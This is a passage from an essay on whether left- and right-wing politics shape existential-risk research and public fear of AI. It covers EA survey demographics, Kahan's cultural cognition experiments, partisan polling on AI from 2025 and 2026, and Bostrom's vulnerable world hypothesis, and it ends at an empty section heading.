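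Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who once worked in existential risk studies and, according to Schuster and Woods, defined such risk by the loss of our "cosmic endowment", extend the criticism to the AI industry in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as overlapping movements behind the race to build human-level AI. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. They argue that companies use talk of safety and benefit to humanity to escape accountability for harm to marginalized groups, and they trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. This history is relevant to where the ideas came from and whom they might serve, but it doesn't show whether an advanced AI system would escape human control. Somebody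 who rejects all seven movements could still worry that it would.

### The complaint that the field leans left

Other critics think the field is already too left-wing. The best available figures describe effective altruism, a related community, rather than risk researchers as a whole. Its 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. About 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right, while 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. The survey's organisers do not know how well the sample represents the movement, and suspect that less engaged members were less likely to take part.

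Among respondents the survey organizers could track from 2022 to 2024, 27 per cent of those who had chosen "left" moved to "centre-left", and very few moved further right. The organizers lost track of 85 per cent of the centre-right respondents from 2022, compared with 73 per cent of the centre-left. This could mean the movement is losing its few conservatives, but only about 60 respondents were centre-right in 2022, and people may have skipped the 2024 survey or given a different email address.

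This imbalance came up almost as soon as the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* appeared on the movement's forum in August 2023. The statement, signed by 18 researchers, called for more varied methods, ethical views and definitions of existential risk. It also called for more geographic, socio-economic, cultural, gender, racial and ability diversity, but did not list political diversity. A forum member who writes as Larks welcomed the aim, called both movements "overwhelmingly left wing", and asked how they might attract more conservatives.

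Futerman doubted that what was missing could be described in terms of party politics, particularly one country's. But he suggested developing an approach to existential risk from the ideas of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century founder of modern conservatism, and thought conservatives should have a lot to say about a project to preserve humanity. Halstead replied that it was strange that a statement favouring broad coalitions did not mention that almost all effective altruists would probably vote Labour or Democrat. Futerman then agreed that the field should include people on the right, but still questioned how useful the left-right distinction was.

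Halstead also wrote that every appeal to diversity he had seen on the forum was really an appeal to fold effective altruism into other left-wing movements. Futerman called this plainly false and pointed to the signatories, who included Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute. Another commenter wrote that much of CSER is indifferent to or disagrees with the activist outlook that outsiders associate with it.

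Florian Jehn, who had signed the statement, argued that a survey could exaggerate how left-wing the movement is, because a position on the centre-left in the United States might belong in the centre or on the centre-right in Europe. That is a fair warning about comparing policies, but it explains less about how people describe themselves. In an earlier survey, about 35 per cent or more of respondents in each of the countries with the most effective altruists called themselves simply "left".

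The socialist complaint that the field is too comfortable with capitalism is compatible with the conservative complaint that its members vote for the left. Someone can vote for a left-of-centre party and still trust markets, technology and expert administration. Cremer and Kemp compare the field's outlook with the "Californian Ideology" of the 1990s, which combined faith in technology with free-market economics.

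### What changes if only extinction counts

One way to test the critics' case is to remove the disputed values and see whether the list changes. Suppose only the death of every human this century counts.

| Danger | With collapse and dystopia included | If only extinction this century counts |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent technological plateau | A catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 scheme | Drops off the list |
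| Permanent worldwide tyranny | A catastrophe for Bostrom and Ord | Drops off the list |
| Nuclear war | Important as a route to collapse | Falls |
| Extreme climate change | Important as a route to collapse | Falls, unless its indirect effects are large |
| Engineered pandemic | High | Stays above natural hazards on most estimates |
| Uncontrolled AI | Highest, for Ord | Stays near the top for those who expect such systems soon |
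| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Low | Stay low |

The plateau is the clearest case of a danger that counts as an existential risk because of techno-utopian values. Counting tyranny as one also depends on a value judgement, but many people outside the field would share it.

The high rank of AI does not depend on wanting a posthuman future. If anything, a narrow test that counts only human extinction makes a hostile AI look worse, because the survival of intelligent machines no longer offsets the loss. The low rank of climate change does not depend on Bostrom's wish to colonize space either. His 2002 essay listed possible sudden extinctions in rough order of probability, and Schuster and Woods note that runaway warming came last. Separating extinction from other catastrophes, as Cremer and Kemp recommend, would therefore probably lower the rank of climate change, the danger that many left-wing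 critics most want ranked higher.

Cremer and Kemp can reply that the table still treats each hazard as if it acted alone. They would ask how much warming adds to the total chance of extinction, including by making wars and pandemics more likely. Suppose everything else carries a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century and severe warming raises that by a tenth, to 5.5 per cent. Warming then adds half a percentage point, at least ten times Cremer and Kemp's best guess for all natural hazards combined. Nobody knows whether a tenth is close to right, but the disagreement is now about how disasters spread, which evidence could in principle settle. In the forum exchange, Futerman told Halstead, who defends the movement's usual view of climate change, that Halstead's view was closer than his own to the expert consensus on climate and existential risk. Futerman objected that the existing research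 handles the question badly.

The test still leaves one large value judgement, about how much worse extinction would be than a lesser disaster. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people and a 10 per cent chance of killing 800 million both mean 80 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only present lives should find the two about equally urgent, but a longtermist will put the first far ahead because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Longtermism may therefore have more effect on whether extinction risks rank above famine or ordinary pandemics than on how they rank against each other.

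### Whether these values are left-wing or right-wing

The field's founding definition contains values, but they don't divide neatly into left and right. Judged by Bobbio's criterion of equality, total utilitarianism is mixed. It gives a stranger's child, or a child born in a thousand years, the same weight as a neighbour's. This is highly egalitarian, and people who put family or nation first object to it. But total utilitarians care about the sum of well-being and not, in itself, about how it is distributed, which much of the left objects to. Longtermism resembles Burke's conservative idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Green activists and religious traditionalists can both dislike the ambition to redesign human beings.

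Some other choices do divide left from right, such as whether to treat capitalism as a cause of catastrophe and, probably, whether to include colonial history in the subject. The critics have good grounds for saying that leaving these topics out is a choice. Defenders can answer that including them is also a choice, which is roughly Halstead's complaint. They can also use the common-cause argument, much of which Cremer and Kemp accept for extinction but not for the deep future. Some who are not critics of the field also want it to be more varied. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), for example, has published a statement in favour of pluralism.

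The effective altruism community leans left, but the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* shows that climate change received its lowest average priority on record, while the priority of AI risk had risen steadily since the survey first included it. Roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 survey's questions about causes, according to Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* If political identity determined the experts' rankings, such a left-leaning community ought to care a great deal about climate change, so members' views about evidence, neglected problems and the long-term future seem to matter more here than how they vote.

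This does not rule out a subtler political influence. To test for one, researchers would have to give left-wing and right-wing experts the same evidence and compare their lists of risks. Fewer than 100 respondents (4.5 per cent) were on the right, and most of them are probably not risk researchers, so there may currently be too few right-wing experts for a good comparison.

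## Whether left-wing and right-wing citizens fear different dangers

Most citizens never read a risk assessment. They form opinions about pandemics or AI from the news, conversation and people they trust, so politics may influence their fears more than it influences those of specialists. In their influential book *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the dangers a group worries about depend on how its members think society should be organized. People who already blame big business for inequality, for example, will readily believe that its factories are poisoning them.

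### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators developed this idea into a testable theory, the cultural cognition thesis. They place people's values on two scales. The first, from hierarchy to equality, measures how far people think rank and traditional roles should decide who gets what. The second, from individualism to community, measures whether people think individuals should look after themselves or society should look after everyone.

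The scale from hierarchy to equality is close to Bobbio's criterion for telling right from left. "Hierarchical individualists" therefore resemble American conservatives, and "egalitarian communitarians" resemble people on the left. But the match is loose, because someone who wants firm moral authority and a generous welfare state is a hierarchical communitarian and could vote for either party.

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues explain why people's values would affect their beliefs about facts. Individualists admire commerce and industry, which the government would have a reason to restrict if they were dangerous. Hierarchical people tend to hear an environmental warning as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians already see industry as selfish and unfair, so they find such warnings easy to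 accept.

The theory also gives individuals a motive to believe what their group believes. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends, relatives and colleagues can make that person lose their support. Conforming can therefore benefit each individual, even if everyone ends up worse off. Kahan and colleagues argue that people who are good at analysing evidence often become more polarized, because they are also good at finding evidence for their own side.

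Kahan and colleagues don't expect every danger to divide people in this way. Most people, whatever their values, follow the experts on power lines, the side effects of antibiotics and the alleged link between mobile phones and tumours, and the researchers regard exceptions such as climate change and nuclear power as pathological. So the theory can help predict which side will fear a danger more once people connect it with their group's identity. It is much less useful for predicting whether they will make that connection, and knowing that matters more for a new danger such as mirror bacteria.

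### An experiment on nanotechnology

To study how people form opinions on a technology they know little about, Kahan's group chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across. According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80 per cent of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

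Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly approved of it. Some commentators concluded that the public would come to like it as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested this "familiarity hypothesis" by giving some participants balanced information about risks and benefits, giving others none, and comparing their opinions. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, puts the sample at 1,850.

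The information divided participants by their values rather than making them all more favourable. Those with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to think that the risks outweighed the benefits, while those who favoured commerce leaned the other way. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that people with pro-commerce values were also more likely to know about the technology already. Kahan argued that enthusiasts learn about new technologies before others do, so the pollsters "have been confusing cause with effect".

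The result suggests that values can divide people over a technology before any party has taken a position on it. It is weaker evidence for the motive Kahan and colleagues propose. One reader may remember how long manufacturers hid the dangers of asbestos, while another may remember scares about harmless products. They could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same paragraph about nanotechnology without worrying about what their friends would think. A division in an experiment is also a poor predictor of one in politics, and nanotechnology never became a prominent dispute between the American parties.

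### When the remedy changes how people judge the evidence

In a second experiment, Kahan and colleagues kept the evidence of a danger the same and changed the remedy that people had in mind. They recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and divided them into three groups. Each group began with a different news story:

- An "anti-pollution" group read that scientists wanted limits on carbon dioxide even stricter than a target approved by the United Nations. The pictures showed smokestacks and a "save the climate" banner.
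- A "geoengineering" group read that scientists wanted more investment in technologies that would deliberately alter the environment to offset warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.
- A control group read about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

Everyone then read the same article on climate science, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, and that the world would face risks for well over 1,000 years even if all emissions stopped immediately. Participants rated how much they trusted the article and how dangerous they considered climate change.

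Hierarchical individualists trusted the study more after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter limits, by 0.17 of a standard deviation. Egalitarian communitarians trusted it less, by 0.20, so the two groups moved closer together by about equal amounts. This was a success by the researchers' standard, since they wanted to reduce cultural conflict over the evidence, not to persuade anyone of a particular conclusion. But about half the improvement came from people losing some confidence in the study, which may be a drawback if the study was sound.

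The geoengineering group was less polarized than the anti-pollution group, but about as polarized as the control group. A congenial remedy therefore did not bring people closer together than no remedy did, but among the Americans an uncongenial one drove them further apart. The remedy also affected how people judged the study more than how much they feared climate change. The gap in fear between the two cultural types did not differ significantly across the conditions.

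Participants in the experiment who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about the climate than the control group. This gives no support to some researchers' earlier worry that talk of geoengineering would make people complacent.

The study later appeared in a journal as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Its fictional news story presented geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter emission limits. In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, a post on the website Skeptical Science, Skuce (2015) objected that the story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering, or even to the opinions of its advocates.

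This is a serious objection to using the result as advice, because a campaigner who described geoengineering accurately, including its risks and limits, might not get the same effect. It weakens the psychological claim less, because even a made-up remedy can show that people judge evidence partly by what accepting it seems to commit them to.

### What a partisan gap measures

Opinion polls seldom include Kahan's scales, so most of the evidence comes as partisan gaps. A simple calculation shows how closely people's answers follow their party. Imagine two parties of equal size, and let *p* be the average of the two shares who answer yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of everyone's answers is *p*(1 − *p*). The part of it that comes from the difference between the parties is (gap/2)². The share of the variation that party explains is therefore

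(gap/2)² ÷ *p*(1 − *p*).

If 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans fear a danger, party explains about 0.8 per cent of the variation in who fears it. The average is 41.5 per cent and half the gap is 4.5 points, so the calculation is 0.045² ÷ (0.415 × 0.585). If the shares were 85 and 15 per cent, party would explain 0.35² ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 49 per cent.

With the 85–15 split, someone who knew a stranger's party could guess the stranger's answer correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with half the time without knowing it. With the 46–37 split, most people in both parties do not report the fear, so the best guess is "no" whatever the person's party.

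A gap of a given size explains more of the variation when few people or nearly everyone gives the answer. A ten-point gap accounts for 1 per cent of the variation if it lies between 45 and 55 per cent, but more than 4 per cent if it lies between 1 and 11 per cent. The formula also ignores independents and doesn't measure political importance. A nine-point gap could be enough to make a danger worth a speech for one party's candidates but not for the other's.

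### Fear of extinction

The 46–37 split comes from a YouGov poll of 2,177 American adult citizens, conducted from February 18 to March 1, 2026. YouGov asked them how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Overall, 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned and 45 per cent were not.

About a third of YouGov's target sample belonged to each party, so sampling error on the gap between them should be roughly 5 points either way. Democrats are probably somewhat more worried than Republicans, but even if the true gap were 14 points, party would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in worry.

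The question was about "a technology", so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons rather than AI. The nine-point difference over extinction may also partly reflect a greater readiness among Democrats to express concern about technology. In the same poll, they were more concerned than Republicans about its effects on the environment (75 per cent against 39), economic inequality (70 against 44) and discrimination (70 against 44). Republicans, however, were more concerned about its effect on moral values (75 per cent against 63).

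Fear of extinction also has little to do with what voters want politicians to work on. Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did name it. So roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general.

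These people may think that nothing can be done or that extinction is far off, and some may have given a pollster a dramatic answer without much thought. In any of these cases, a small partisan gap in fear is weak evidence of how the parties would behave if the subject became urgent.

Asking people to name dangers themselves is a better test of whether left and right fear different things. In *British public perception of existential risks*, a study for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. The survey ran from July 31 to August 2, 2024. Everyone had three spaces, so people who worried about everything could not name more dangers than anyone else.

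After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 58 per cent of British adults would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics and 25 per cent cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9 per cent would name AI. That figure probably understates how many find an AI catastrophe plausible, because about 17 per cent picked AI or robots when YouGov offered the British public a list in 2023.

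Elsey and Moss then compared voters for different parties, allowing for sex, age, education and ethnicity. As cultural cognition would predict, people who had voted for Labour or the Liberal Democrats were more likely to name climate change than people who had voted for the Conservatives or for Reform, a party to their right.

More surprisingly, Reform voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, although Reform's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Elsey and Moss advise caution about this result, suggesting that Reform voters may have mentioned AI more often only because fewer of them used one of their three spaces on climate change. If so, the survey shows one large political difference, over climate change, and the difference over AI follows from it. Asking voters to rate each danger separately would test this explanation.

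What people disagree about may help explain why party and fear of extinction are only weakly connected. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists. It covered 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

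The guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled permanently, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast the technology would advance and whether people could recover from failures. Differences in values mattered more in arguments about AI companions.

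There is no familiar left-wing or right-wing position on how quickly AI will improve, which might help explain why party predicts so little. But podcast guests are not a sample of citizens, and Koçak and colleagues point out that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones. A supporter of the theory of cultural cognition would add that values can influence forecasts even when nobody mentions those values.

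### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. People can be thinking of anything from homework to job losses when they answer, so the question doesn't measure fear of extinction. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and counted independents who leaned towards a party as its supporters.

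Two years earlier, Republicans had been clearly more worried than Democrats. The Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023, which implies that it had been 59 per cent. The Democratic share rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and then to 51. The 13-point gap had closed but not reversed. The public as a whole has stayed worried since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited.

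This history fits poorly with a simple version of cultural cognition. Large companies build AI for profit, so hierarchical individualists should have worried about it less than egalitarian communitarians. But for several years, the party that contains most hierarchical individualists was the more concerned one. People's basic values also rarely change much in two years, so events or signals from party leaders more likely explain the narrowing gap.

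The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked more detailed questions in a survey of 1,320 American adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative. Differences by age and AI use were much larger than the difference by party. The figure was 47 per cent among people under 30, compared with 30 per cent among those over 64. It was 54 per cent among people who had not used AI in the past month, compared with 29 per cent among heavy users.

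The partisan gap grew when the question touched on something the parties already argued about:

| Expected effect of AI over the next ten years | Democrats who expect harm | Republicans who expect harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
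| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

YouGov's questions about technology also showed a large partisan gap on the environment. The simplest explanation is that people extend their existing disagreements about the environment to AI. If so, a danger from AI could become partisan merely because campaigners describe it as an environmental or economic problem.

Views can also shift in both parties at once. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Most respondents took both surveys, so the change is unlikely to come from a different mix of participants.

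A study with a larger sample seems to point the other way. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they expected to gain and lose from AI. Their paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, argues that these beliefs could easily become part of party politics. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the final version appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

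Borwein et al. used a statistical method to group people by the pattern of their answers and found four sets of beliefs. Some people expected AI to help workers do their jobs and bring consumers lower prices and better products. Others expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay job losses over policies that would help workers adapt. The researchers conclude that these beliefs already divide voters along existing party lines.

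This is compatible with Pew's figures, because two people can give the same answer, "more concerned than excited", for different reasons, one because of employers and the other because of what chatbots may do to children or to religious faith. But Borwein and colleagues studied beliefs about the economy, where left and right have long-standing positions, so their result is not evidence that the parties also divide over losing control of AI.

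### Companies and regulators

Republicans and Democrats have diverged more clearly in their opinions of some AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 gives well-known companies a reputation score. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the difference was 12 points by the May 2026 edition. These are points on a reputation scale, not percentages of people, so the variance formula does not apply.

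Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, even though it had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A person's party therefore does not predict a single attitude to all AI companies.

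John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, told Axios that its surveys had for a decade shown big technology companies as more left-leaning, and that the AI companies other than Anthropic had since moved to the right. This shift could reconcile cultural cognition with the Pew series. If conservatives associated Silicon Valley with the left in 2023, fear of AI would have fit their political loyalties better then than it does now.

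The explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the results were known. A theory that can explain greater fear on either side can't predict which side will be more afraid unless researchers first measure, separately, what the technology means to each group.

Trust in regulators changed even more. Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The 2026 answers come from 5,119 adults interviewed between February 17 and 23, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives these shares with little or no confidence:

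| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Distrust of government regulation rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, so Republicans went from being 16 points more distrustful than Democrats to 13 points less. If Republicans distrusted AI regulators because conservatives are wary of the state, they should still have been the more distrustful party in 2026. Many respondents seem to have answered according to who was running the government.

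Other surveys fit this reading. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 Americans whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats said they did. For the European Union the figures were 33 and 54 per cent, so Democrats trusted Europe's regulators more than their own, as Anderson and Bishop point out. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 50 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. Republicans also had much more trust in the military (77 per cent against 47) and the police (71 against 45), but conservative values may matter more to those gaps than who is president.

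Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In its survey of 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans answered "too little", according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The summer figures were 80 and 58 per cent. (The centre's two publications give different spring figures for independents, 72 and 61 per cent.)

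Annenberg reasonably emphasizes that majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. The gap of over 20 points is harder to interpret, because a Republican who wants stricter rules may still hesitate to tell a pollster that Trump's government has fallen short, while a Democrat may gladly say so without having thought much about AI.

In the spring survey, Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump. Among Democrats, 73 per cent said "better", compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues. In each party, 22 per cent thought the two would have done about the same, compared with only 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans on immigration. AI was therefore less partisan than the usual subjects of American politics, but a 65-point gap is still large.

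The variance formula puts all these answers on one scale. The last column is approximate because the calculation assumes the parties are equal in size.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 0.01% |
| AI will be bad for the country (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 41% | 36% | 0.3% |
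| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, early 2026) | 46% | 37% | 0.8% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew, February 2026) | 65% | 53% | 1.5% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew, February 2026) | 74% | 61% | 1.9% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, summer 2026) | 80% | 58% | 5.7% |
| Concerned about technology's effect on the environment (YouGov, early 2026) | 75% | 39% | 13% |
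| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (Annenberg, spring 2026) | 73% | 8% | 44% |

Party barely predicts whether Americans worry about AI, and only weakly predicts whether they fear extinction. It is a better predictor of their views on the environment or the government's record. The last row partly measures party itself, because the question names the two candidates. But voters who know little about AI may also rely on party when judging a real proposal linked to a president.

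## Where left and right part over remedies

People who agree about a danger may still disagree about what to do, because almost any remedy costs somebody money, gives somebody power and restricts somebody's freedom. Even if a tax-funded programme and a rule that makes companies pay reduced a risk by the same amount, a socialist and a free-market conservative would care which was chosen. The remedy people have in mind can even affect how far they trust the evidence, as in the geoengineering experiment.

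Bostrom has made the best-known case that some dangers may call for drastic remedies. He discusses much stronger policing and global governance, both of which alarm many people on the left and the right.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back because they cannot un-invent a technology.

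Bostrom's main example is a version of history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, a government could close every physics department and confiscate glass and batteries, but somebody would work out the secret or leak it, and some people would hide their materials. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed before the authorities got control, if they ever did.

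The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
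- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set this bar lower than existential catastrophe because he thinks a disaster of that size would already justify measures that people would otherwise reasonably reject. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

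He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- "Easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about. The weapon need not be trivial to make if it is deadly enough. Five semi-skilled people who could produce one small nuclear bomb in a year might not threaten civilization, but five who could produce a pathogen capable of killing billions would.
- "Safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use destructive weapons. Each Cold War superpower could hide nuclear missiles in submarines, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, both would have had a reason to strike first.
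- "Worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that current emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- "Surprising strangelets": well-meaning people cause a disaster by accident, for example with a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider this chance negligible, but experts do make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

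### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technological development, changing the motives of those who might do harm, building extremely effective policing, and building effective global governance.

Stopping all technological development would cause the permanent plateau that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe. He much prefers slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This can provide more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

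Changing motives does little against the "easy nukes" kind of danger. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even roughly, how many such people a disaster would require. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, that shift covers only a tenth to a twentieth of the range. This weakens the case, often made on the left, for treating the social causes of violence rather than expanding the police. Motives matter more when only a few governments can do the damage.

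Policing deals with individuals, and Bostrom's most extreme illustration of it is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems flag suspicious behaviour to an official, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or the police. Bostrom supposes that this might one day cost about $140 per person per year, or roughly $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people.

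Policing does not stop governments from attacking each other or refusing to cut their emissions, so those dangers need global governance. Other dangers need both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He applies the comparison even to a country that refused the controls because its constitution protected privacy.

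Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build these powers after a black ball appears. A surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would make oppression easier for whoever later took control of it.

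Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon all things considered. He warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories.

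### The liberal reply

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends political liberty and rapid technological progress even if some technologies would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents them. It argues that one invention can be the antidote to another. Surveillance might stop a bioterrorist, but so might cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, the priority is to find it in time.

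The essay concludes that people should draw many balls at once. If ten inventions include one black ball and its antidote, and they arrive one at a time in random order, the black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the antidote. If the inventions arrive in two batches of five, the black ball and antidote have a 4/9 chance of being in the same batch. The chance that the black ball comes first is then half of the remaining 5/9, or about 28 per cent. Drawing faster also helps when a late antidote can still work, because it shortens the time between the black ball and its antidote.

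The calculation assumes that an antidote exists and works as soon as somebody invents it, neither of which is safe to assume. A vaccine still needs to be tested, manufactured and delivered while the pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom also notes that there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons. If a black ball has no antidote, faster invention only means discovering it sooner.

The essay is more convincing about the dangers of the state. A world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would have reasons to crush dissent and block any invention that threatened its position. It would probably keep nuclear weapons and would need an AI system that watched everyone and could summon armed police, which is close to what AI safety researchers most fear. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it well. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels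 when they could tax them. Bans can also restrain the wrong people. If an international body prohibited a cheaper way of enriching uranium, peaceful companies would be more likely to comply than North Korea.

A reader on the forum found the essay reasonable but thought it didn't really disagree with Bostrom. The essay's author replied that the paper explicitly calls for worldwide surveillance if the urn contains certain black balls. Both have a point, because Bostrom says what complete protection would require but does not decide whether that protection would justify the measures. The essay accepts that modest international oversight of nuclear weapons, AI and biological weapons might help.

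Hanson, who advised pushing for policies that left and right aren't already fighting over, is another sceptic. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Thiel's fear of a world state

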